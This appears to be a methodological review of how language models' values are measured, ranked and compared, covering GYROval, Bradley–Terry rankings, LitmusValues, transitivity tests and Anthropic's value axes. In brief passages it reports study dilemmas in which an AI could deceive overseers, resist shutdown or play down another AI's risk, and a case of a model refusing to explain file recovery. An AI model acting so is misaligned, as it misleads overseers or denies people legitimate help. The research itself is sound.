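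Didenko and colleagues compared each W with the values from 20,000 sets of random rankings. The last column below gives the value that only 5% of those sets exceeded.

| Condition varied | Rankings | Models | W, emancipative axis | W, secular axis | Chance level | Exceeded by 5% of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 20 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Theme | 7 | 20 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
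| Language | 2 | 11 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Temperature | 2 | 11 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

All eight values are well above chance, so the ranking is not arbitrary, but exceeding chance is a weak standard. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about the Friedman test, a significance test that uses the same ranks. A significant result shows that at least one model's ranks differ consistently from the others', but not which model's. The result can be significant even when only the top and bottom models keep consistent ranks and the order of the models between them varies.

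The rankings could not be perfectly stable across roles (W = 1) even if the role made no difference to any model, because each role has its own 28 items per axis and a different 28 would produce a slightly different ranking. Didenko and colleagues estimated the attainable maximum by repeatedly reassigning items to roles at random. The average correlation between roles was 0.653 on the emancipative axis, against an attainable 0.798, and 0.347 on the secular axis, against 0.559. Changing the role therefore reorders the models more than the choice of items would explain. Changing the theme may not do so on the secular axis, where the correlation between themes was 0.413, close to the attainable 0.436.

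### Firm extremes and moving levels

The top and bottom of the ranking held up best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. GPT-5 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro stayed in the bottom quarter of the emancipative axis in every role. In the middle, Didenko and colleagues report moves of 9 to 14 places out of 20. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ranked 4th on the secular axis in one role and 18th in another. (T-Lite, a Russian model, did slightly more than that range allows, with ranks of 4th and 19th on the emancipative axis.)

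Scores moved even where ranks did not. Averaged over the panel and both axes, the share of answers on the counted pole was:

| Role | Share on the counted pole |
|---|---|
| Judging another person's behaviour | 79.7% |
| Advising | 66.9% |
| Choosing on a person's behalf | 61.9% |
| Acting as an agent | 57.3% |

The highest and lowest roles differ by 0.224 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the highest and lowest themes by 0.207. Some of the gap between roles may come from the scenarios, since each role has its own. Either way, the overall average of about 66% depends on giving the four roles equal space. The same models, behaving the same way, would have averaged 57% on a panel of only agent scenarios and 80% on one of only judgments.

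The models moved by different amounts between roles, so their ranking can change with the role. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek v3.2 had a gap of 0.071 between its highest and lowest role, while the Russian model GigaChat 2 Max had a gap of 0.461. Small gaps mean little, because averages over 28 items per role are noisy. A model with no sensitivity to role and a share of about 60% could show a gap of roughly 0.19 if its items were independent draws. The median gap was 0.349, however, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the differences between roles.

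A fixed panel can therefore support a comparison between models at the extremes without supporting an absolute score for any of them. On these items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more emancipative than GPT-5 in every role. Saying that a model "is 66% emancipative" has no clear meaning unless the mix of roles and themes is also given. An analyst who wants to rank two models near the middle of the ranking has to say first what the models will be used for.

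### Thousands of answers, about 225 observations

Didenko and colleagues collected between 6,338 and 11,200 answers from each model. At temperature 0, nearly all the repeats were identical, and the typical model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time. An analyst who treated the answers as independent would therefore report misleadingly small errors.

The survey formula applied earlier to tests of computer code corrects for this. With N answers in total, k to each item, and a correlation of ρ between repeats, the *effective sample size* is

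N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The median correlation was 0.985. For 225 rows with 30 answers each, the formula gives an effective sample size of 6,750 / (1 + 29 × 0.985), or about 228. Across the twenty models, the effective sample size ranged from 214 to 296. For a share of 66%, the standard error would be 0.6 percentage points with 6,750 independent answers and 3.2 points with 225.

Miller recommends avoiding the problem at its source. First average the repeats for each item, then calculate the standard error across these item averages. He treats the items as a sample from a much larger set of questions that the researcher might have asked. With n items and K repeats of each, the variance of a model's average score is

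(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Here x is the model's true average on an item, and σ² is the variance of its answers across repeats of that item. More repeats shrink the second term but not the first, so beyond a certain point only more items help. In Miller's example, a model's chances of giving a certain answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Asking each item twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. At temperature 0 a model's answers hardly vary between repeats, so GYROval's 29 extra runs per item added very little.

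The same reasoning applies to items that are related but not identical, such as paraphrases of one scenario. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when he accounted for the shared passages and 0.44 when he did not. This threefold difference comes from questions that share a passage, although *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements his methods, attributes it to repeated answers. In a value panel, a scenario and all its variants should count as one unit.

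The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. Didenko and colleagues compared English with Russian for eleven models on two axes, which gave 22 comparisons. Eleven differences were significant after a correction for the number of tests when they treated every answer as independent, but none were when they used the scenario as the unit. The first analysis shows that some models answer these particular scenarios slightly differently in Russian. Most people who say that language changes a model's values mean that the difference would also appear on other scenarios, which this analysis cannot establish.

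The number of items also explains why the middle of the ranking is so unsettled. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference between two models that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. For two models with shares near 66%, steady answers and a correlation of 0.5, this difference is about 9 percentage points with 225 items and about 12.5 points with the 112 items of a single axis. The twenty models spanned 28.8 points, so neighbours in the ranking were on average 1.5 points apart.

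### Weak points of the study

The most serious weakness is that Didenko and colleagues kept the option order fixed. An automated check could identify which option carried the counted pole in 141 rows, and it was the second option in 129 of them. A model that favors second options would therefore look secular and emancipative. Averaged over the panel, the share of second options chosen and the share of counted answers differ by no more than 0.006 in any role. The second options were also slightly longer and more heavily hedged, so models could have chosen them for reasons unrelated to values.

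A high W does not help here. A preference for the second slot would follow a model through every role and theme, and could even make the ranking look more stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second option in at least 78.5% of its answers in every role, and Sonar Pro in at most 67.6%. This could be a steady difference in values, a steady difference in slot preference, or some of each. The researchers ran a pilot with both orders and found no substantial effect, but their records do not show how many items or models it covered. Fifteen runs in each order would have cost the same as thirty in one, and would have been far more informative. (Separating response bias from content in an existing dataset takes further checks on the scale itself.)

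The study also used a single prompt template. Didenko and colleagues write that the procedure is robust to incidental changes in the prompt, but they acknowledge among their limitations that they did not test any. They did test whether it was robust to changes in role, theme, language and temperature.

No people answered the items, so there is no human baseline to show whether an emancipative share of 66% is higher or lower than the public's in any country, or whether the scenarios make the emancipative option look more sensible. This matters less for comparisons between models, because they all had the same options.

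Finally, two of the twenty names may belong to one model. Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, both from Yandex, gave identical sets of answers to all 214 items for which they had usable replies, and failed on the same items. Some agreement is likely because models answer steadily at temperature 0, but two independent models would be unlikely to match on every item. Didenko and colleagues conclude that the panel effectively contains 19 models, but they kept both names in the analysis. Comparing the full pattern of answers for every pair of models is a quick way to catch such duplicates before calculating anything else.

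### A similar W and the opposite conclusion

Trhlik and colleagues also used Kendall's W, in an exploratory part of their study of writing tasks. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics in five contexts: a plain request, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. Automatic classifiers scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits, and the researchers ranked the models on each trait within each context. W averaged 0.66, ranging from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise. They concluded that every ranking of the models depended on context. Didenko and colleagues found a similar W across roles, 0.686 with both axes combined, but concluded that the ranking was preserved.

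The main reason is that the two teams used different standards. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the ranking stayed the same and found that it did not, while Didenko and colleagues tested whether it was more stable than chance and found that it was. Each finding also fits the other team's data. With five contexts, the chance level for W is 0.2, and all eleven traits in the study by Trhlik and colleagues exceeded it, though fear only just did. When W is converted to an average rank correlation, the result is about 0.58 both between two writing contexts and between two roles.

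The size of the differences behind the ranks is a better reason to read the two results differently. In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, no personality trait varied by more than 1.6 percentage points across all the models and contexts, so models could swap places without changing much. They say the result shows noisy leaderboards rather than wild changes in behaviour. GYROval's models were up to 28.8 points apart, so its highest and lowest ranks deserve more weight. Also, one study measured emotional tone in essays, while the other measured choices between two courses of action.

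Two of the figures that Didenko and colleagues cite in this comparison do not quite fit it. The median difference of 0.3 points is the distance between each model's texts and reference texts by another model, GPT-5.2, but they take it as a sign of how closely the nine models cluster. The rank correlation of 0.96 describes how consistently a single model orders 50 possible outcomes, not the order of the models, though they cite it as evidence of broad stability across contexts.

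W also depends on which conditions a researcher includes. The nine models' ranking on the video script differed greatly from their rankings in the other contexts, with an average correlation of 0.36, so a study without the video script would probably have reported a more stable ranking. Trhlik and colleagues therefore also measure stability more directly by splitting the variance in the scores into three parts. On average, 40% came from differences between models, 40% from context effects shared by all the models, and 20% from models reacting differently to the same context, which is the only part that can reorder them. GYROval's crossed design would allow the same calculation, but Didenko and colleagues have not yet done it, so the share of its variance from models reacting differently to the same role is unknown.

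## Ranking values within each model and comparing the rankings

GYROval's scores work because every item sets the two poles of one axis against each other. With many values, a value's simple share of wins becomes misleading because it depends on which other values it faces. Honesty might win 80% of its comparisons when it mostly faces humour, but 40% when it mostly faces the safety of children. Ranking a model's values therefore requires a method that accounts for the strength of each opponent, usually the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo ratings used in chess.

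### From choices to strengths

The Bradley–Terry model gives each value i a strength θ_i. The probability that a language model chooses value i over value j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a model chooses honesty over loyalty 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and loyalty over humour 80% of the time, the formula predicts honesty over humour at odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, even if no item compared those two directly. A researcher can therefore rank many values without testing every pair.

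The standard way to find the strengths is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. If w_ij is the number of times the model chose i over j, the fit maximises

Σ w_ij log P(i over j)

At the best fit, each value's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Adding 5 to every strength would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the data determine only the differences between strengths, and the analyst sets the zero point by convention. A value that wins every contest has no finite strength, because a higher strength always fits better. A model that always picked the higher-ranked of any two values would therefore have no finite strengths at all. Analysts can add a mild penalty on extreme strengths, but the largest strengths then depend partly on the penalty.

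An Elo score is the same strength in different units:

Elo = 1500 + 400 θ / ln(10)

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and one unit of θ is about 174 points. In chess, players' ratings change after each game, so the order of the games matters. A fixed snapshot of a language model does not improve between items, so it makes more sense to fit all its choices at once.

### A separate ranking of 3,302 values for each model

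A researcher who signs as Tim on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each language model's answers in the stress-test data of Zhang, Sleight and colleagues. The post is an interim note on a topic that Tim explored only lightly, but it is a good example of what such rankings can do. It ranks 3,302 values using the 43,960 high-disagreement scenarios. Tim treats each scenario as a contest between its two values and adds a term to correct for questions phrased to favour one of them.

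An automatic grader scores how strongly the reply expresses each value, so these contests are not quite forced choices. In one scenario, a volunteer on a child abuse case asks how police recover deleted files, which sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance. The grader gave the reply 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so legal justice wins the contest even though the model refused to help with the investigation.

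The rankings broadly match the models' reputations. Copyright protection ranks very high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for Grok 4, while values such as "customer service orientation" rank high for GPT-4.1-mini. Tim also found that Claude's and Grok's rankings were negatively correlated, though the post doesn't include the coefficient. The correlation would probably be higher on ordinary requests, because Zhang, Sleight and colleagues chose scenarios on which models disagreed.

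There is also little data on each value. With two values per scenario, each value is in about 27 contests on average, and the scenarios cover at most 0.8% of the 5.4 million possible pairs. Even if all 27 contests were evenly matched and the opponents' strengths were known exactly, a value's estimated strength would have a standard error of about 0.4.

### Comparing strengths from separate fits

Tim gives the strengths of two values, "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint", for two models:

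| | Dramatic craft | Narrative restraint | Difference | Implied probability of dramatic craft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 3.69 (12th) | −3.41 (986th) | 7.10 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.71 (6th) | −0.02 (568th) | 1.73 | 0.85 |

The scores 3.69 and 1.71 can't be compared directly, because each fit has its own zero point. Differences between scores within a fit can be compared across models, but they measure only how reliably each model's answers favour one value over another. Suppose a model's underlying preference for one value over another has size u, and random noise of size s affects each contest. The probability of choosing the first value is then 1 / (1 + exp(−u/s)). The fit recovers only the ratio u/s, so doubling the preference has the same effect as halving the noise.

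Grok 4's larger gap could therefore mean that it has a stronger preference for dramatic writing, or just that it follows its preference more consistently. The noise also includes variation between scenarios with the same value labels, and errors by the grader, since blunt replies may be easier to score than balanced ones. This uncertainty matters for any claim that one model has a stronger preference for drama than another, but not for predicting which value will win the next contest of the same kind.

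Merging the two models' answers also gives a smaller difference in strength than averaging their separate differences. If each model contributes the same number of contests between these two values, dramatic craft wins (0.999 + 0.849) / 2 = 92.4% of them. Converting this back to a difference in strength gives ln(0.924 / 0.076), or about 2.5. The average of the two differences is (7.10 + 1.73) / 2, or about 4.4, which implies a probability of 98.8%. The merged result is lower because the formula flattens out near 100%, so most of Grok 4's extra 5.4 units add very little probability.

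The figure of 2.5 correctly describes the merged answers, in which about one choice in 13 goes to narrative restraint. But GPT-4.1-mini made more than 99% of the choices for narrative restraint, so 2.5 describes Grok 4 poorly and also overstates GPT-4.1-mini's preference. The average of 4.4 is no more reliable, because it depends heavily on the extreme estimate for Grok 4. If that estimate were 10 instead of 7.10, the average would rise by almost 1.5, although Grok 4's behaviour would hardly change. Large differences are also the hardest to estimate, because they depend on a few contrary choices.

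### How well the rankings predict behaviour

To test the rankings, Tim fitted them on a random 90% of the contests, predicted the winners of the other 10%, and repeated this 50 times. Random guesses would be correct half the time. The predictions were correct 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Low accuracy could mean that a model's values are close in strength, that its choices depend on context, or that the grader's scores are noisy.

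Even at 88.1%, a ranking may not be specific to its model. The list includes values like "ethical negligence" and "manipulation", which most models would probably avoid, so another model's ranking might predict many of the same contests. To decide whether to pool, an analyst should compare a model's own ranking with one pooled from the other models, on the same held-out contests. Tim did not run this comparison.

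Tim also checked whether the rankings carry over to longer conversations, using Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI system questions another. Tim tested 20 pairs of values on the four models with high held-out accuracy, with four runs per pair. A grader scored how much the model embodied each value on a scale from 1 to 10. Within each model, the value with the higher strength scored higher more often than chance, though less reliably for GPT-4.1-mini, whose predicted differences were smaller. Predictions of which of two models would lean further towards a value were accurate for only some pairs of models.

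This is modest support, since there were only 20 pairs and Tim chose ones for which the rankings predicted large differences. In a separate test, Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values, but this generally did not change whether the model refused. A ranking of values in ordinary replies may therefore reveal little about which borderline requests a model will refuse.

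### Separate, joint and pooled rankings

An analyst with forced choices from several models can fit each model separately and compare the rank orders. Ranks avoid the problem of different noise levels, but they lose the size of the differences. GPT-4.1-mini ranks dramatic craft six places higher than Grok 4 does, yet Grok 4 chooses it over narrative restraint more reliably. Ranks also exaggerate small differences when values are close together. In GPT-4.1-mini's ranking, dramatic craft and narrative restraint are 562 places apart but differ by only 1.73 units of strength, so an error of 0.4 units corresponds to about 130 places on average.

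Another option is to fit all the models together, with a shared strength for each value and a term for how each model departs from it:

log odds of i over j for model m = (θ_i + δ_mi) − (θ_j + δ_mj)

The departure δ has to vary by value as well as by model. A single number added to all of one model's strengths would cancel out of every difference. A single multiplier per model would only make some models more decisive than others. Every model would still have the same ranking (or its exact reverse, if the multiplier were negative), which would be wrong for most pairs of models.

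A free δ for every value in every model would mean nearly 40,000 terms for twelve models and 3,302 values, and the joint fit would reproduce the separate ones. The joint fit becomes useful when the analyst also pulls δs estimated from little data towards zero, which is a form of partial pooling. A joint fit makes it easier to test whether two models differ on a value, but each model's estimate then depends on which other models are in the panel.

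The last option is to merge all the choices and fit one pooled ranking. Besides hiding who chose what, merging can create a pattern that none of the models has. Suppose three models always choose according to these rankings:

- Model A: honesty, kindness, freedom
- Model B: kindness, freedom, honesty
- Model C: freedom, honesty, kindness

In the merged answers, honesty beats kindness, kindness beats freedom, and freedom beats honesty, each two times in three. Condorcet described the same paradox among voters in the eighteenth century. Each value wins half its comparisons overall, so the pooled fit gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair.

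### LitmusValues

Two published systems avoid this by giving each model its own ranking. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents LitmusValues, which ranks 16 broad values, such as truthfulness, care and privacy, drawn from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out principles for their models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and labelled the values that support each action. When a model chooses an action, the values that support it are counted as beating those that support the other action, and each value's Elo rating is calculated from these results.

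The researchers tested more than 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Privacy ranked first or second in all of the developers' flagship models, and creativity, adaptability and learning ranked near the bottom. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These four ranks average about 6, which is far from care's rank in any of the four models. A pooled ranking would therefore be misleading about care, although it would still be informative about privacy.

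When asked directly which of two values matters more, the models gave very different rankings from those inferred from their choices in the dilemmas. The rank correlation between the two was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both models ranked privacy 14th when asked but first in their choices. Chiu and colleagues conclude that choices are the better guide, partly because they were more consistent across contexts than the stated answers were across wordings. But the direct questions were abstract, while many of the dilemmas concern an AI system that could deceive its overseers or resist a shutdown, and privacy may matter more in those situations.

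A ranking from such dilemmas also cannot show why a model made a choice. In one dilemma, the model monitors another AI system that may be dangerous but provides healthcare to vulnerable people. Care and protection support playing down the risk, while protection, professionalism and truthfulness support reporting it. If the model reports the risk, the ranking counts a win for professionalism over care, even if professionalism had nothing to do with the decision. One choice produces several such wins, so an analyst should calculate the uncertainty from the number of dilemmas rather than the number of wins.

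The rankings also depend on who is affected. Across ten models, privacy ranked an average of 5.9 places higher when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AI systems, and communication ranked an average of 6.3 places lower. A Bradley–Terry or Elo ranking gives each value a single strength for all situations, so it averages over differences like these.

### The AI Values Dashboard

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), covers newer models but ranks people, companies and countries rather than abstract values. In June 2026 it displayed Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues had also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answers questions such as which of two people it trusts more to do the right thing. It gives a brief reason before choosing, with its separate reasoning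 setting turned off.

The Center for AI Safety asks about every pair once in each order. It drops refusals, fits a separate Bradley–Terry model for each language model by maximum likelihood, and converts the strengths to Elo scores. It also publishes the rankings for each question, which is useful because trusting someone and wanting to work for them are different preferences.

Asking in both orders prevents a preference for the first or second slot from favouring any particular name, but the preference still distorts the scores. Suppose a model prefers one company to another by 2 units of strength, and the first slot adds another 2 units to whichever option appears there. The model chooses the preferred company 98% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 74%, which corresponds to a difference of only 1.05 units, or about 180 Elo points instead of 350,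 though the ranking is unchanged. Two models with the same preferences but different slot biases would therefore have different Elo gaps, so comparing their ranks is safer. Adding a term for slot to the fit, like Tim's term for phrasing, would largely correct this.

### Are the preferences transitive?

All these rankings assume that preferences are *transitive*, meaning that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The fit will produce a ranking even if they are not. Mazeika and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. This is good evidence that the models' preferences are not entirely incoherent. But the triples came from 500 very different outcomes, so many of the comparisons may have been easy. Cycles are more likely among options that are close in value.

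Mazeika and colleagues also used a more flexible formula than Bradley–Terry, a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A model can then be steady about some outcomes and erratic about others, whereas Bradley–Terry has no separate noise term for each option. The Thurstonian model still ranks the outcomes by a single number, μ, so it too fails to represent cycles.

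*Incoherent Values?* tests the assumption more strictly. It takes 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and uses seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best. For example, one set runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to feeling the most intense happiness of their life. The models compared the versions with each other and with 30 unrelated statements, such as one alligator being saved from death. Bradley–Terry implies that if a model prefers one version to another, it should choose the preferred version over any unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses the other version over that statement.

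When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But when the versions were compared with the unrelated statements, the share of wins rose or stayed level at every step from the worst version to the best in only 59.5% of cases. For example, GLM-4.5-Hybrid twice became less likely to choose a person's happiness over the alligator as the happiness grew stronger. The researchers conclude that current models are substantially less coherent than earlier work suggested.

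The test is very strict, though. A ladder has six steps, and a single dip, however small, fails the whole curve. If dips were independent, a chance of about 8% at each step would be enough to produce the 59.5%. A dip is also not necessarily a cycle. A model that chooses happiness over the alligator 90% of the time at one level and 85% at the next still prefers happiness at both. And a model that ignores the ladder passes easily, because a flat line never falls:

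| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning on | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, reasoning off | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score for never falling and the lowest share of significant trends, and its average curve is notably flat. GLM-4.5 base is a text predictor without the later training that would make it an assistant. It is at a disadvantage because the researchers scored it from its exact probabilities rather than from 20 answers per comparison, so even a tiny dip counts against it.

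For all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the share of curves that never fall, with the largest increase in the smallest model, from 25.3% to 58.2%. For GLM-4.5-Hybrid, it lowered the share from 79.5% to 70.7%. Rankings from models with different reasoning settings may therefore differ in reliability as well as in content. Coherence did not always increase with size, since GPT-5.4-mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

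The most useful result for ranking values comes from a prediction test. The researchers fitted an equation closely resembling Bradley–Terry, in which an outcome's strength changes by a constant amount with each step of the ladder. On held-out comparisons, they measured how often the equation gave a higher probability to a case where the model chose the ladder option than to a case where it did not. The average was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps. A single scale of strengths can evidently predict most choices between outcomes but still get many close comparisons wrong.

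Transitivity is less certain to hold for values such as honesty and kindness, because different scenarios can call for different priorities. An analyst can check it by comparing the predicted and actual shares for each pair of values. This is feasible with LitmusValues, because its 16 values form only 120 pairs, with at least 25 dilemmas per pair on average. With 3,302 values, most pairs are never compared, so the data can hardly test the assumption.

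## Placing all models on common axes

Ranking thousands of values separately for every model produces lists too long to compare by eye. Researchers can instead compare models on a few *axes*, each a line between two groups of values, such as warmth at one end and rigor at the other. They pool all the models' data to define the axes, then calculate each model's position separately. If two models have opposite leanings, merging their answers would show no clear preference, but their separate positions would be at opposite ends of the axis.

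### Components and factors

Take a table with one row per reply and one column per value, and rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from row to row:

t = Σ_v a_v z_v

Here z_v is the rescaled score for value v, and the squares of the weights a_v must add up to one. The second component is the weighted sum that has the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

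Suppose warmth and rigor correlate at −0.6. The first component is then (warmth − rigor)/√2, which accounts for 1.6 of the total variance of 2, or 80%. The second component, (warmth + rigor)/√2, accounts for the other 20% and separates replies high in both from replies low in both. An analyst who keeps only the first component cannot tell those replies apart.

*Factor analysis* starts from an assumption about where the scores come from:

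z_v = λ_v1 f_1 + … + λ_vk f_k + e_v

The f's are a few hidden factors, the *loadings* λ measure how strongly each factor affects value v, and e_v is the part specific to that value. Factors explain only the variance that several values share, whereas components summarise all of it.

Either method gives every row a score on each axis, and a model's position is the average score of its rows. This position is relative to the pool, because the rescaling sets the pool's average to zero. A model that looks warm among three reserved models could look reserved if the other three were warmer.

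The axes also depend on what each row represents. If each row is a conversation, the axes mostly describe how conversations differ, and the models may hardly differ along them. Using one row per model gives axes that describe how models differ, but leaves far fewer rows from which to estimate them.

### From 3,307 values to a taxonomy

The longest list of values from real use comes from Huang and colleagues, who extracted it from conversations with Claude. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find values that a reply endorsed, introduced or implied by redirecting a request. Human reviewers who checked a sample judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

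To organise the 3,307 labels, they turned each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places labels with similar meanings close together, and grouped neighbouring labels into 266 clusters. They combined these into 26 clusters and then into five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal values. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all the values expressed. Because the clusters group values by meaning, two values can share a cluster even if no reply expressed both.

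The main results merge several Claude models, but an appendix separates them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet shared eight of their ten most common values, while Claude 3 Opus looked different. It more often strongly supported the values users expressed, and also more often strongly resisted them. But its users brought it different work, most often academic papers (17.2%) and creative writing (15.3%), so Huang and colleagues also compared the models on similar tasks.

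| | 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support, all tasks | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2%* | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong resistance, all tasks | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4%* | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software | 0.7%* | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Helpfulness, all tasks | 24.0% | 22.3% | 10.5% |
| Helpfulness, software | 9.0%* | 8.5% | 17.5% |

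*From the mixed sample, which is mostly 3.5 Sonnet.

Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" when the task is held constant. The figures for support in creative writing are consistent with that, but those for resistance are not. Opus resisted users about three times as often as 3.5 Sonnet overall, but slightly less often in both matched tasks. The gap in helpfulness also reversed in software. Opus may still resist more in other kinds of work, but we cannot tell from the overall percentages alone whether the model or its users caused the difference.

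### Controls for natural conversations

In natural conversations, users choose which model to use and what to ask it, so a measured difference between two models also includes the difference between the requests they received. A fixed question panel avoids this problem because every model gets the same requests, whose average effect cancels out when two models are compared.

Statistical control is meant to remove the effect of the requests. The usual method is to predict each value from features of the conversation, such as its task and topic, and then analyse only what the prediction leaves unexplained. This works only as well as the labels describe those features. Two conversations may both be labelled "relationship advice" when one user is joking about a flatmate's cooking and the other is describing a violent partner.

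Controlling for the values a user expresses can also remove some of the model's own effect, because a warm reply may make the user warmer. Natural conversations are still worth using because they show what people really ask, so researchers don't have to guess which scenarios to write.

### Anthropic's four axes

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, applies such controls to three newer models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The researchers grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339. They sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had set a subjective task, drawing equally from the three models and from the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. A Claude model marked each value as present or absent in each conversation and labelled the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

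After controlling for task, topic and user values, the researchers looked for values that tend to appear together. They kept four axes:

- **Deference vs. Caution**: accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm
- **Warmth vs. Rigor**: encouragement and care, or accuracy and precision
- **Depth vs. Brevity**: explaining in depth, or doing only what the user asked
- **Candor vs. Execution**: admitting uncertainty, or producing a polished and confident result

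Anthropic states that these axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study, the figure is about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. The second wording is safer to quote. If the controls had removed a third of the original variation, for example, the axes would capture only 10% of the total.

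Fifteen percent is well above chance, since four principal components of 339 unrelated, rescaled values would capture only 4/339, or 1.2%. But 85% of the remaining variation lies off the axes. Some of it is probably labelling noise, and some could be real differences between models. Two models with identical positions on all four axes could still differ on many values.

The table gives the models' positions in standard deviations (σ) from the mean of all conversations.

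| Model | Deference vs. Caution | Warmth vs. Rigor | Depth vs. Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14σ to deference | 0.17σ to warmth | 0.14σ to brevity |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09σ to deference | 0.10σ to rigor | 0.08σ to brevity |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.24σ to caution | about 0.07σ to rigor | 0.23σ to depth |

The 0.07σ follows from the other two positions on that axis, since three equally sampled models must average zero. By these positions, Opus 4.6 leans slightly more towards rigor than Opus 4.7, although Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as leaning that way the most. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards candor and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

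With about 103,000 conversations per model, the standard error of a model's position is only about 0.003σ, so sampling error cannot explain these differences. The differences are still small. On Deference vs. Caution, the variance between models is (0.14² + 0.09² + 0.24²)/3 = 0.028, so only about 3% of the variation along the axis lies between models. The share is about the same for Depth vs. Brevity and about half that for Warmth vs. Rigor. Even the widest gap, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, is only 0.38σ. If scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time.

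Claude's expressed values also varied by language, with the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could form different impressions of its quality. Each model's position is an average across 20 equally weighted languages, so it may not match what a user sees in any one of them.

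The names of the axes also make their two ends sound more opposed than they are. The Decoder reports that deference tended to come with less caution, and warmth with less rigor, but that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. A conversation in the middle of the candor axis may therefore contain plenty of both candor and execution, or neither.

### When a Claude model assigns the labels

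According to The Decoder, Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, labelled the replies of all three. If it labels too many replies as warm regardless of which model wrote them, the bias is the same for every model and cancels out of the comparison. But if it labels warmth more readily in its own style of writing, the bias does not cancel, and Sonnet 4.6 will look warmer than the two Opus models. Huang and colleagues suggest one advantage of using Claude to label Claude's replies, which is that it may better understand the principles behind them.

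The labeller can also affect the axes, because they depend on which labels occur together. If Sonnet 4.6 treats "warmth" and "encouragement" as near-synonyms, it will mark both whenever it marks one, and the axis will partly describe Sonnet 4.6's vocabulary.

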